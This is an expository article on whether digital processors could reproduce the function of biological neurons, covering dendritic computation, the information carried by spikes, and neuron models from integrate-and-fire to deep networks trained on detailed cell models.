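# Whether conventional processors could do the work of biological neurons, and what neural prostheses show

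## Neurons, processors and what it means to reproduce a function

Neurons are the cells that carry and combine signals in the brain, spinal cord and nerves. A conventional processor is a clocked digital chip that runs stored programs, like the one in a phone or laptop. Whether a network of such chips could do the work of neurons is partly a practical question, because engineers already build neural prostheses, devices that stand in for damaged nervous tissue. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses on the auditory nerve, and researchers have tested implants in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. Philosophers have taken the idea further and asked what would happen to a mind if someone replaced its neurons with chips, one at a time, until none remained.

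The question of whether a device can have the same effects on neighbouring cells as the neuron it replaces is easily confused with the question of whether a brain full of such devices would still have experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Experiments can measure the effects on neighbouring cells, but even a perfect match may settle nothing about experience.

### From synapse to spike

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive and combine most of its inputs, and an axon, the fibre that carries its output away. The output travels down the axon as spikes (or action potentials), which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the first cell affects the second, usually by releasing a chemical.

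*Brain-like hardware, do we need it?* describes what happens at a synapse when a spike reaches the end of an axon. The axon releases a chemical transmitter into a narrow gap, the transmitter binds to receptors on the far side, and the receptors switch on a current of ions in the receiving cell. At an excitatory synapse the current pushes the cell's voltage towards the point of firing, and at an inhibitory one it works against that.

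One such push is typically less than a thousandth of a volt, according to the textbook chapter *summation of synaptic potentials*, so many have to combine before the cell fires. Stingl, Draguhn and Both (2024) write in *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* that a neuron in the central nervous system usually has thousands or tens of thousands of synapses. They add that most single synapses must be weak, since otherwise the brain's background activity would keep every cell firing constantly.

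Dendrites combine a neuron's inputs, and they do much more than add them. Even a dendrite with no special machinery behaves like a leaky cable, in which a pulse shrinks and spreads out in time as it travels. An inhibitory synapse on the pulse's path can wipe it out, while the same synapse on a different branch barely affects it. Most dendrites also contain ion channels that open when the local voltage rises. Two inputs that are each too weak to do much can therefore set off a dendritic spike, much larger than their sum, if they arrive together on one branch. In *Local processors*, Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) describe one kind of dendritic spike that spreads only about 30 micrometres along its branch but lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. The order of inputs can matter too. Stingl and colleagues report that on some branches a quick run of inputs at neighbouring synapses produces an especially strong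 response only if it starts at the tip and moves towards the cell body.

If enough voltage remains at the start of the axon to cross a threshold, the cell fires a brief pulse called a spike. Gerstner and Kistler's *Spiking Neuron Models* gives the spike a duration of 1 to 2 milliseconds and a height of about 100 millivolts. Stronger input does not make the spike taller. The timing of spikes does vary, and researchers can measure how much information is carried by the spike train, the sequence of times at which the neuron fires. Each spike travels down the axon to the next synapses, often thousands of them, where the process starts again in other cells.

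The rule that gives a neuron's output spikes from the history of its inputs is its input–output function. The word "history" matters, because an event on a branch 80 milliseconds ago may still be affecting the cell now. (Neurons also influence one another through slower chemical signals that a copy of the spikes alone would miss.)

### The processor in the same terms

The layout of the conventional processor goes back to a 1945 report by the mathematician John von Neumann. Ray Kurzweil lists its parts in his foreword to von Neumann's *The Computer & the Brain* (1958): a central unit for arithmetic and logic, a memory that holds both the program and the data, a counter that tracks the current place in the program, and channels for input and output. Each instruction specifies an operation and the memory address of the number it applies to. With each tick of a clock, the transistors, which are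 tiny electrical switches, settle into a new pattern of on and off.

A processor receives its input as a list of numbers in memory, such as the times when spikes arrived, rather than through synapses. It combines them by arithmetic instead of in dendrites, and it applies a threshold by comparing two numbers. Its "spike" is another number written to memory. Other hardware must turn that number into a voltage or a chemical before anything outside the chip responds to it.

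No part of a computer corresponds to one neuron. A transistor is a switch with no record of what happened 80 milliseconds earlier. A processor core, the part of a chip that runs a program, is far more general than a neuron. Depending on the program, it can simulate one cell in great detail or thousands crudely.

The unit in an artificial neural network has the best claim to be the counterpart of a neuron, since it descends from an idea about neurons. But it is a point neuron, a model that treats the whole cell as one electrical unit and ignores the shape of its dendrites. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) contrasts this single sum with real cortical cells, whose branches differ in their distance from the cell body, their ion channels and the grouping of their synapses. *Single Biological Neurons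 as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reports that an artificial network needed five to eight layers of units to match a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron.

A common example is the logical operation XOR, which responds to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A single layer of artificial units cannot compute it, but Hu and colleagues write that a single branch of a human dendrite can. The evidence for this is somewhat indirect. According to *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, experimenters recorded an unusual dendritic response in human cells, then used a model constrained by those recordings to show that the response could support XOR.

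### Where the comparison came from

The practice of describing neurons as logical switches is older than the modern computer. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, reasoned that if a neuron either fires or does not, its firing behaves like a statement that is either true or false. They assumed that a fixed number of synapses must be active within a short window for the cell to fire, regardless of their position or the cell's earlier activity. They also assumed that one active inhibitory synapse prevents firing, that the only significant delays occur at synapses, and that the network's structure never changes. Under these assumptions, a cell with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two and "or" if its threshold is one.

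They could connect these idealised cells into networks designed to produce a particular behaviour. For example, a cold object held to the skin for a moment feels warm, while one held there longer feels only cold, and a handful of cells with the right delays reproduces this illusion. They also remarked that such networks, given a tape and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract description of a computer.

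Later work on dendrites has shown that a synapse's position on the neuron matters, contrary to McCulloch and Pitts's assumption. They did know that real networks change. They proved that any network with alterable synapses has an equivalent with fixed synapses and loops, but warned that they did not consider this formal equivalence an explanation of how learning happens. The same caution applies to inferring that two systems share a mechanism because their behaviour matches.

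Von Neumann used their notation in his 1945 computer design, and the historian Tara Abraham considers their paper significant for his later work. He returned to the comparison in lectures for Yale that he was too ill to deliver. According to History of Information, the manuscript was still unfinished when he died on 8 February 1957. In it he calls the nervous system "prima facie" digital, then qualifies this at length. He argued that if a neuron responds to particular combinations of synapses, synapses should be counted as the basic working parts instead of cells, which might raise the count by a factor of 10 to 100. Even that factor looks too low given the synapse numbers from Stingl and colleagues.

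He also compared neurons with the vacuum tubes and transistors of the 1950s, which were some 10,000 to 100,000 times faster but used 100 million to a billion times as much space and energy. He therefore expected brains to do many things at once and computers to do them more nearly one after another. Doing parallel work in sequence takes more memory, because the machine has to store early results while it works out the later ones. Programs that simulate neurons on a conventional processor still need this extra memory. The processor updates one cell, stores the result, updates the next, and advances simulated time only after updating every cell.

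### Why a processor could do the job in principle

*Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) notes that Paul and Patricia Churchland, in their foreword to von Neumann's book, called the brain a massively parallel analog machine. Voltages in a dendrite vary smoothly, while a processor uses numbers of limited precision and changes them in steps. This difference is less of an obstacle than it might seem.

Suppose somebody has equations that give, for any present state of the cell and any present input, how fast each voltage and each ion channel is changing. The program stores the state, works out the rates of change, moves everything forward by a short interval, and repeats:

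new state ≈ old state + (rate of change × length of the step)

With this simplest of methods, halving the step roughly halves the error and doubles the work. Using more digits reduces the rounding error. For well-behaved equations and a limited stretch of time, the programmer can keep the error below a tolerance chosen in advance, given enough time and memory. This requires care near the threshold, where a tiny error can decide whether the cell fires. However, von Neumann estimated that the nervous system's own signals are precise to only two or three decimal digits, and ordinary computer arithmetic carries more than twice as many.

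The argument does not depend on which processor runs the program, because Turing showed that one computing machine, with suitable instructions, can imitate any other. Kurzweil's foreword describes a bolder claim, that because the brain obeys natural law, its information processing cannot exceed what such a machine can do. That inference assumes that the laws governing neurons are computable. Most people who simulate neurons take this for granted, but Turing's theorem is about machines and does not prove it.

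The phrase "given enough time" can hide a very large difference in speed. In 1951 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had equations for the spike in the squid's giant axon, but the Cambridge University computer was about to go out of service for six months or so, so Huxley solved them on a hand-operated calculator. Computing one travelling spike took him about three weeks, according to a recollection by Hodgkin that the International Society of Biomechanics quotes. His calculation produced the spike, but roughly a billion times more slowly than the axon, which needs a couple of milliseconds.

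The argument from computability thus leaves the question of speed open. It also depends on having the right equations, and equations for a squid axon do not cover the dendrites of a cortical cell. To copy a particular neuron, an engineer also needs that neuron's parameters. Two neurons can obey the same equations and behave quite differently because their dendritic trees have different shapes, their ion channels have different densities, and their thousands of synapses differ in position and strength.

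The last gap between simulating a neuron and replacing it is physical, because a simulated transmitter molecule cannot bind to a real receptor. A simulation is a program that represents the neuron's state in numbers, whereas a replacement takes the neuron's place, receives its inputs and has the same effects on the surrounding cells. A replacement may well contain a simulation, but it also needs sensors and outputs.

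### Four demands on a copy

"Reproducing a neuron's function" can therefore mean several things, some much harder than others. For example, a hypothetical neuron in the part of a mouse's cortex that handles touch has 8,000 synapses. Its lower dendrites receive signals about one whisker, and its upper dendrites receive feedback from other parts of the cortex. It fires a single spike when something touches the whisker and a burst of spikes when touch and feedback coincide. Its axon reaches 3,000 other neurons.

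The least demanding test is to predict the cell's spikes offline. Researchers record ten minutes of the cell's inputs and outputs, give the inputs to a program, and compare the program's spike train with the real one, preferably using a part of the recording that they didn't use to build the program. It doesn't matter if the computation takes a week. A decent overall score can still mislead, because a program might predict every isolated spike but miss the bursts, which are the more interesting part of this cell's behaviour.

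A stricter demand is to make the same predictions in real time. The program cannot look ahead in the recording, and it has to finish each step before the next input arrives. McCulloch and Pitts put the delay between impulses reaching a neuron and the neuron's own impulse at a little over half a millisecond, which gives an idea of the deadline. A processor that is fast on average still misses the deadline if it stalls for 20 milliseconds just as the whisker touches something.

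Driving the living neighbours correctly is harder still. A device that replaces a dead cell has to detect what arrives on thousands of axons and deliver the right effect to each of 3,000 targets. Forcing a target to fire with a jolt of current is a poor substitute for a small input at one spot on its dendrites, which the target would normally combine with all its other inputs. Errors can also feed back into the device. In a test on recorded data, the inputs stay the same whatever the program predicts, so a wrong spike doesn't affect them. In living tissue, the neighbours react to a wrong spike and their reactions return to the device as input. The error may then die away or grow, and good predictions from recordings don't show which will happen.

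The hardest requirement is that the device keep behaving as the neuron would have after learning and change. According to Stingl and colleagues, a spike also runs backwards into the cell's own dendrites, where its timing relative to an incoming signal can strengthen or weaken the synapse. Hu and colleagues describe changes in neurons that occur over seconds to weeks, some of which last a lifetime. A device that copies the cell only as it was on the day of the operation will gradually become less like what the cell would have become. A processor can also change by rewriting the numbers in its memory, but the engineer has to supply the rule for rewriting them.

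That rule is also hard to check, because the original cell is gone. Suppose that a month later the mouse has learned that a touch on that whisker means food. If the cell had survived, it might by then have been firing bursts at every touch or hardly firing at all, and the only evidence for either comes from similar cells that are still alive.

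## How much information a spike carries

A device that replaces a neuron has to send spikes to other cells, so an engineer needs to know how much information those spikes carry. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s, measures this in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Most of the neurons described below convey roughly one to four bits per spike, but such a small output doesn't necessarily make a cell easy to replace.

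### Entropy and an early estimate

The basic quantity is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a signal is. If a signal can take several forms, and form *i* turns up with probability p_i, then

entropy = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits per toss, because most tosses turn out as expected. A choice among 32 equally likely pictures has five bits, because 2⁵ = 32.

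The spikes of one neuron all look much the same, so any information they carry has to lie in their timing. In 1952 MacKay and McCulloch, in *The Limiting Information Capacity of a Neuronal Link*, calculated how much information the timing could carry. McCulloch had earlier helped to create the model of the neuron as an on–off switch, which carries at most one bit per time slot. In the 1952 paper, they instead treated the gap between successive spikes as the message. They supposed that at 50 spikes per second, gaps might range from 4 to 36 milliseconds. The delay at a synapse varies by only about 0.05 milliseconds, so they counted gaps that differ by this much as distinct. This gives 640 possible gaps, or about 9.3 bits per spike and just under 500 bits per second. For cells firing several hundred times a second, the same reasoning gave 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second.

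They attached little importance to the exact figures. The calculation assumes that all gaps are equally likely, whatever came before, and that the receiving cell can distinguish two gaps that differ by a twentieth of a millisecond. They were disputing the argument that the brain must use an on–off code because such a code is efficient, and a rough upper limit was enough for that. *Transmission of information by the axon*, a later analysis of the same problem, concludes that random variation in timing and the refractory period (a short dead time after each spike) limit the capacity under physiological conditions.

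### The direct method

An upper limit doesn't show how much of the capacity a real neuron uses. In 1998 Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, measured this in a fly. They recorded from H1, a cell in the fly's visual system that fires more when the scene moves inward across the eye and less when it moves outward. H1 gets its input from thousands of synapses, and cells of its type help the fly to control its flight. The researchers held a fly still in front of a screen on which a pattern of vertical stripes jittered left and right at random. Their method is known as the direct method because it needs no theory of which features of the motion the spikes stand for. It works as follows:

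1. Cut time into short bins, for example of 3 milliseconds, and write 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without one.
2. Join neighbouring bins into "words". Ten bins make a 30-millisecond word such as 0010000100. There are 1,024 possible words of this length, although many of them rarely or never occur.
3. Show the fly a long stretch of varied motion, count how often each word turns up, and put the frequencies into the entropy formula. The result is the total entropy.
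4. Show the fly one stretch of motion over and over. Pick a moment, say 2.4 seconds after the start, collect the words that begin there in all the repeats, and compute their entropy. Do the same for every other moment and take the average. Since the motion was identical each time, this leftover variation is the noise entropy.
5. Subtract the noise entropy from the total entropy.

Suppose a cell uses only four words, equally often, so its total entropy is two bits per word. If the cell produces one of two equally likely words each time a given moment of the film repeats, the noise entropy is one bit. Each word then carries the remaining one bit about the film.

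For H1, with 3-millisecond bins, the total entropy was 157 bits per second and the information was 78 bits per second, or 1.8 bits per spike. H1 therefore used about half of its capacity. Strong and colleagues found about the same fraction with bins from 800 milliseconds, which hold about thirty spikes each, down to 2 milliseconds. With bins finer than 3 milliseconds, the information rose to about 90 bits per second, so the exact timing of spikes was not just noise. If it had been, finer bins would have raised the total entropy and the noise entropy equally.

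The method needs a lot of data. At 40 spikes per second, a 100-millisecond stretch has roughly 200,000 reasonably likely words, and seeing each of them even once takes hours of recording. With too little data, the entropies come out too low. The noise entropy is underestimated most, because it depends on the number of repeats, so the information comes out too high. To correct for this, Strong and colleagues computed the entropy from larger and larger portions of their data and extrapolated to an infinite amount. They also checked the result against a lower bound that depends on how often the same word turns up twice. It helped that an H1 cell can be recorded for many hours.

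### Where the ceiling comes from

The statement that H1 uses about half its capacity is easier to judge with the ceiling worked out. Suppose that spikes occur independently of one another at an average rate *r*, and that the bins have a small width Δt. The chance of a spike in any one bin is then rΔt. A spike is a fairly surprising event and conveys log₂(1/(rΔt)) bits. A silent bin conveys very little, but there are many silent bins for every spike, and together they add about log₂ e, or 1.44 bits, per spike. Hence

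entropy per spike ≈ log₂(1/(rΔt)) + log₂ e = log₂(e/(rΔt))

At 40 spikes per second and 3-millisecond bins, rΔt is 0.12. The spike itself contributes 3.06 bits and the silence 1.44, which makes 4.5 bits per spike, or 180 bits per second. The formula is an approximation for small bins, and Strong and colleagues' maximum for these numbers is slightly lower, at 17.8 bits in 100 milliseconds, or 178 bits per second. H1's actual entropy was about 3.6 bits per spike. It was below the maximum because real spikes depend on one another; for example, a cell cannot fire again immediately after a spike.

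Halving the bin width raises this ceiling by exactly one bit per spike. With bins of 0.05 milliseconds, the precision that MacKay and McCulloch assumed, the ceiling rises to more than ten bits. A spike's capacity therefore depends on the timing precision, and the useful precision depends on the cells that send and receive the spike.

### Pairs of spikes and fractions of a millisecond

Dividing the total information by the number of spikes gives an average, which doesn't show whether each spike contributes independently. Brenner, Strong and colleagues (2000), in *Synergy in a Neural Code*, tested this by measuring how much information a single H1 spike conveys on its own. Their calculation starts from the cell's firing rate at each moment of a repeated film. If the rate never changed, a spike would convey nothing about the film. If the cell fired only during a quarter of the film, at four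 times its average rate, each spike would narrow the possible moments to that quarter and so convey two bits.

A single H1 spike conveyed 1.53 bits. At 37 spikes per second, independent spikes would have conveyed 56 bits per second, but the direct method gave 75 for the same experiment. The extra information came from combinations of spikes. Two spikes a few milliseconds apart conveyed up to about 130% more than the same two spikes taken separately. At somewhat longer gaps they were slightly redundant, and beyond 30 to 40 milliseconds they were independent. Across repeats of the film, Brenner and colleagues saw that closely spaced spikes tended to shift together, so the gap between them was more reproducible than the time of either one.

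A replacement device that sends every spike exactly one millisecond late preserves all the gaps between spikes. If it instead makes a separate random error of a millisecond on each spike, the average error may be no larger, but the gaps between the closest spikes become unreliable, and in H1 those gaps are the most informative.

The precise timing of spikes also carries information when a fly sees more natural motion. In the laboratory experiments, the stripes jumped to a new position every 2 milliseconds, unlike the motion a fly normally sees. For *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli* (2008), Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues took their flies outdoors to the place where they had caught them. A motor turned each fly along paths modelled on recordings of flies in free flight, so the motion changed slowly, with almost nothing faster than 30 cycles per second. Timing the spikes in bins of half a millisecond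 or less, instead of 2 milliseconds, still revealed nearly 30% more information, or almost one extra bit in the time a fly takes to react.

Some of this extra information was about how the fly had turned. Pairs of spikes that looked identical in 2-millisecond bins had different gaps between them when sorted into 0.2-millisecond bins, and the different gaps followed different turning movements. The experiment was not entirely natural, since the motor turned the flies at half speed and did not tilt them or carry them forward. But it answers the objection that H1 is precise only when the stimulus is unnaturally fast.

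### Mammals, and one fly compared with another

Results from flies may not hold for mammals. Reinagel and Reid applied the direct method to anaesthetised cats in *Temporal Coding of Visual Information in the Thalamus* (2000). They recorded from the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eye to the cortex, while the brightness of a blank screen changed at random 128 times a second. Eleven cells conveyed between 15 and 102 bits per second, averaged 3.6 bits per spike, and used about 53% of their capacity. The best cell timed some spikes to within about 0.6 milliseconds, and its 102 bits per second would support one reliable yes-or-no decision roughly every 10 milliseconds.

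Reinagel and Reid selected these cells from 27 they had recorded, dropping most of the others because the recordings were not clean enough for this kind of analysis. They also noted that the flickering screen may have been an unusually strong stimulus for some cells.

In some of the cat cells, patterns of spikes contributed up to a quarter of the information. In one cell that often fired in bursts, the patterns were redundant. *Encoding of Visual Information by LGN Bursts* helps explain why, reporting that in the same part of the thalamus, a spike within a burst carried about half as much information as an ordinary spike, while a whole burst carried about three times as much. An average over all spikes hides this difference. A device that missed a whole burst would lose about as much information as one that missed three ordinary spikes, however many spikes the burst contained.

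Strong and colleagues also looked briefly at published recordings from motion-sensitive cells in the visual cortex of monkeys and got about 2 bits per spike. *Diagrammatic expansion for the mutual-information rate in the realm of limited statistics* (Kühn, Mahuas and Ferrari, 2025) gives a lower estimate for the rat retina. In one experiment, 30 cells conveyed between about 5 and 20 bits per second, with an average of 0.9 bits per spike. The paper's method adds up the entropies of single bins and corrects the sum for correlations between pairs of bins, instead of counting whole words. On simulated spike trains, it needed only about 50 repeats of the stimulus, while the direct method still gave too high an estimate with around 100.

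Kühn and colleagues attribute the low figure mainly to their cells' high firing rates, since information per spike falls as the rate rises. The direct method's tendency to overestimate may explain a smaller part of the difference, in which case some of the older figures are a little high.

These numbers can't be used to rank the different animals' cells, because the experiments used different stimuli, and the stimulus makes a large difference even within one cell. According to *Reproducibility and variability in neural spike trains* (1997), H1 fires irregularly when the scene moves at a constant speed but much more repeatably when the speed keeps changing. Its spikes then carry more than twice the information that one would predict from its irregular firing under constant motion.

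The same cell also differs between individuals. Schneidman, Brenner and colleagues, in *Universality and individuality in a neural code*, showed the same film to nine flies and recorded from H1 in each. The information rate ranged from about 50 to 150 bits per second, while the information per spike was nearly constant at 2.4 bits. But the flies used their spike patterns differently. Someone who knows which fly a spike train came from, and knows that fly's code, can extract 92 bits per second on average, compared with 64 for someone who has only the pooled code of all nine.

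A replacement built from recordings of other individuals would probably have a similar problem. The cells that receive H1's spikes have presumably developed alongside their own fly's version of the code. A device based on the average fly might send them about the right number of spikes and still lose some of the information. Researchers can identify H1 in every fly, but most neurons in a mammal's cortex have no exact counterpart in another animal.

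### Few bits out, but how much work?

For the link between a replacement and its neighbours, the figures are encouraging. The simplest way to transmit H1's spike train is to send a 1 or a 0 for every 3-millisecond bin, which takes 333 bits per second. An ideal code would need about 157. Even at a precision of a tenth of a millisecond, the simple scheme takes only 10,000 bits per second, which is easy for modern electronics. (The traffic is a much bigger problem in a simulation of a whole brain, where billions of cells have to exchange spikes.)

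The total entropy is the right number for this purpose, rather than the 78 bits per second of information. The direct method counts any variation that the chosen stimulus does not explain as noise, and some of that variation may matter to the animal. In the outdoor experiment, passing clouds changed the light from one repeat to the next, and some spikes came earlier when the light was brighter. The analysis counted these shifts as noise, even though they were responses to the light.

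The choice of stimulus can make a working neuron look useless. The fly neuron H1 does not respond to vertical motion. An experimenter who showed the fly only vertical motion would measure almost no information from H1, but that would not show that the fly could do without the cell.

*Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in much larger groups of neurons. In one data set, a mouse saw striped patterns at 32 different orientations while researchers recorded from 8,991 cells in its visual cortex. The paper estimates that 63 cells were enough to halve the uncertainty about which pattern was on the screen, and that 613 came within 1% of removing it. A choice among 32 patterns contains only five bits, so the other 8,000 or so cells could add almost nothing. The number of cells needed could be very different for the full range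 of things a mouse sees.

Li and colleagues also assume that, for any given picture, the cells vary independently. This assumption fitted the responses to stripes well but those to natural images less well. *Coding of visual information by precisely correlated spikes* (1998) gives another reason for caution, reporting that taking account of precise timing between two strongly correlated cells in the thalamus yielded about 20% more information. A replacement for one of these cells would need to time its spikes relative to its neighbour's as well as to the stimulus.

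Preserving the information also doesn't guarantee that a device does the neuron's job. An artificial H1 that swapped the real cell's responses to inward and outward motion would convey just as many bits in an experiment where both directions were equally common, but it would tend to steer the fly the wrong way. Smaller faults can barely affect the measurement. Reinagel and Reid estimated by simulation that missing 2% of the spikes would lower their information figure by 1.4%, and that adding 2% false ones would lower it by 2.8%. A device with such errors would convey almost as many bits per second as the real neuron, but in living tissue every false spike reaches thousands of other cells.

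The size of an output is not a measure of the work needed to produce it. Imagine two boxes that each receive a list of 40 whole numbers every second and reply "yes" or "no". The first says "yes" if the first number on the list is odd. The second says "yes" if some selection of the numbers adds up to exactly one million. Suppose the lists are chosen so that each box says "yes" half the time.

The direct method gives the same result for both boxes. The total entropy is one bit per list, and repeating a list always produces the same answer, so the noise entropy is zero and the information is one bit. The same wire, carrying one bit per second, would do for either. But the first box only has to check the last digit of one number, while the second has about 1.1 trillion possible selections to consider. A clever program can split the list into two halves and combine the results, but it still has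 to work out about two million sums before it can answer "no".

By contrast, a length of axon does hardly any calculation, though it passes on everything it receives, perhaps a hundred bits per second.

A neuron receives far more information than it sends. If each of the hypothetical whisker cell's 8,000 synapses receives five independent spikes per second, timed to the nearest millisecond, the formula for the ceiling gives about 9 bits per spike, or some 360,000 bits per second in all. Real inputs are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but it is probably still far above the hundred or so bits per second that leave the cell. A cell could send the same number of bits whether it ignored all but one of its synapses, which would make it very easy to imitate, or compared thousands of inputs across its branches over the previous 80 milliseconds.

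## Reproducing one neuron in software

One way to find out how much work a neuron does between its inputs and its output is to write a program that does the same work, then simplify it until it fails. Neuroscientists' models range from an equation that fits on one line to systems of thousands of equations for a single cell. The simple models predict real spikes surprisingly well, but mainly in tests that bypass the dendrites.

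### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a point neuron with one changing quantity, the voltage V, which is zero when the cell is at rest. Inputs push V up or down, and between inputs it leaks back towards zero:

rate of change of V = −V/τ + input

The time constant τ sets how slowly the voltage V leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V to zero.

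With τ at 20 milliseconds and steps of 1 millisecond, V loses a twentieth of its value in each step. Suppose that the threshold is 15 millivolts, that each excitatory input adds 5 millivolts, and that each inhibitory input subtracts 5. (Most real inputs are much weaker, but strong ones make for a shorter example.)

| Millisecond | Inputs | V after the leak | V after the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
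| 1 | two excitatory | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | none | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | one excitatory | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 | one inhibitory | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| 5 | two excitatory | 7.9 | 17.9, so the cell fires and V returns to 0 |
| 6 | one excitatory | 0 | 5.0 |

Because of the leak, whether the cell fires depends on when its inputs arrive. Three excitatory inputs in the same millisecond bring V to 15 and fire the cell, but if they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, V never gets above 9.8.

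This model is more realistic than McCulloch and Pitts's on–off cell because each input's effect on V fades over time, and inhibition subtracts from V instead of automatically preventing a spike. However, like any point neuron, it doesn't account for where on the cell an input arrives.

### Ion channels and branches

In the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the spike is just a rule that the programmer added. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the squid axon replace that rule with ion channels, and here V is the actual voltage across the membrane:

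C × rate of change of V = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

I is the current entering the cell, and C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The other terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the largest conductance its channels can provide, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The quantities m, h and n vary between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, in which its rate of change depends on V.

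When a stimulus raises V, m rises quickly. Sodium then flows in and raises V further, which opens more sodium channels. About a millisecond later h has fallen, which shuts the sodium channels, and n has risen, which lets potassium out and pulls V down again. Since h takes a few milliseconds to recover, the cell can't fire again immediately. The four equations produce the threshold, the shape of the spike and the dead time after it, so none of these has to be programmed separately.

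A compartmental model extends this to the whole cell. It divides the dendrites into many short pieces, each with its own voltage and channels, and adds a current between neighbouring pieces proportional to the difference in their voltages. If the equations and parameters are right, the effects of a synapse's position appear without extra rules. For example, an inhibitory synapse on a pulse's path drains current from the pieces the pulse has to cross.

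Models this realistic require many measurements and a lot of computation. A widely used example, published by Hay and colleagues in 2011, represents a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. Pyramidal cells are the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. The model's dendritic compartments contain 12 kinds of ion channel, some of them unevenly distributed over the dendritic tree, and a simulation has to solve thousands of equations at every step.

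### Predicting the spikes of real cells

A more detailed neuron model doesn't automatically give better predictions. *How Good are Neuron Models?* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) describes a long-standing division of opinion between detailed Hodgkin-Huxley-style models and simple integrate-and-fire models. Researchers tested both in a series of public competitions. The organisers injected a fluctuating current into a real neuron and recorded its spikes. They gave entrants both the current and the spikes for one part of the recording, but only the current for another part, in which entrants had to predict every spike.

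The 2009 round drew 33 submissions. In the category where the current went directly into the cell body, the winning model predicted 81.6% of the spikes, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How good are neuron models?* (2013). It was a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron whose threshold rises after each spike and then falls back, so a cell that has just fired needs a stronger input to fire again. The best models in an earlier round had also added a second variable of this kind to the basic equation.

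The 81.6% is probably the competition's official score and not a plain count of spikes. *Parameter Estimation of Two Spiking Neuron Models With Meta-Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* explains how the scoring worked. A predicted spike counted as a match if it came within 4 milliseconds of a real one, with a correction for matches that would occur by chance. If the model and the cell fire equally often, the formula reduces to

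score = (matches − chance matches) / (spikes − chance matches)

Suppose a cell and a model each fire 100 times in 10 seconds. A spike placed at random has about an 8% chance of landing within 4 milliseconds of one of the cell's spikes, so chance alone would produce about 8 matches. The score subtracts those 8 from both the number of matches and the 100 possible, so a model with 75 matches scores 67/92, or 0.73.

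The organisers then divided this by a score for how closely the cell's own responses to the same current matched each other. A neuron that receives the same current twice does not produce exactly the same spikes, partly because its ion channels open and close somewhat at random. If repeated recordings of the example cell matched each other with a score of 0.85, the model's final score would be 0.73/0.85, or 86%. No program that knows only the current could match every repeat perfectly, since the repeats differ. A replacement would only need to produce spikes that resemble the cell's as closely as the cell's own spikes resemble one another from repeat to repeat.

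Some cells respond much less consistently to the same input than others. In *Experimentally Verified Parameter Sets for Modelling Heterogeneous Neocortical Pyramidal-Cell Populations*, researchers injected the same current into each cell twice, ten minutes apart, and excluded the 13% of cells whose two spike trains matched with a score below 0.75. The study's models therefore reproduce only the more predictable cells.

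A bigger reservation about the good scores is that the test covers only the last step, from the current at the cell body to the spike. An electrode in the cell body bypasses the synapses and dendrites and delivers one current whose value the modeller always knows. A simple model with a moving threshold handles this last step well, but testing whether it could also do the work of the dendrites requires thousands of separate inputs arriving all over the dendritic tree.

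### A deep network trained on a detailed model

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, built such a test from simulations. They ran the layer 5 model with random spikes arriving at excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over its dendrites, and recorded its voltage and output spikes. They then trained artificial neural networks to use the recent input spikes to estimate, for each millisecond, the voltage and the probability that the cell was firing. They scored the networks on simulations not used in training.

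The researchers first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. An artificial network with a single hidden unit (one unit between its inputs and its outputs) was enough to reproduce it. The network's learned weights decreased exponentially with the age of the input, and the researchers could read the neuron's time constant from that decrease.

The layer 5 cell was much harder to reproduce. Beniaguev and colleagues tried many networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and none gave a good fit. They succeeded with a temporally convolutional network of seven layers with 128 units each. Each layer computes the same set of weighted sums at successive points in the recent past and passes the results to the next layer. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, the version published in *Neuron* in 2021, reports that five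 to eight layers are needed and that the network also handled inputs well outside the range it had trained on.

The seven-layer network accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. It ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartmental model because it replaced thousands of equations with a fixed set of multiplications and additions.

Beniaguev and colleagues report that the network predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to a randomly chosen one in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

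An AUC of 0.9911 means that a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired has a 99.11% chance of getting a higher spike probability from the network than a randomly chosen silent one. This is different from getting 99% of the spikes right. A cell that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for every spike, and on average about nine of them get a higher spike probability than the millisecond in which the cell fired. Many of the nine are probably right next to the true spike, which would be only a small timing error, but some may not be.

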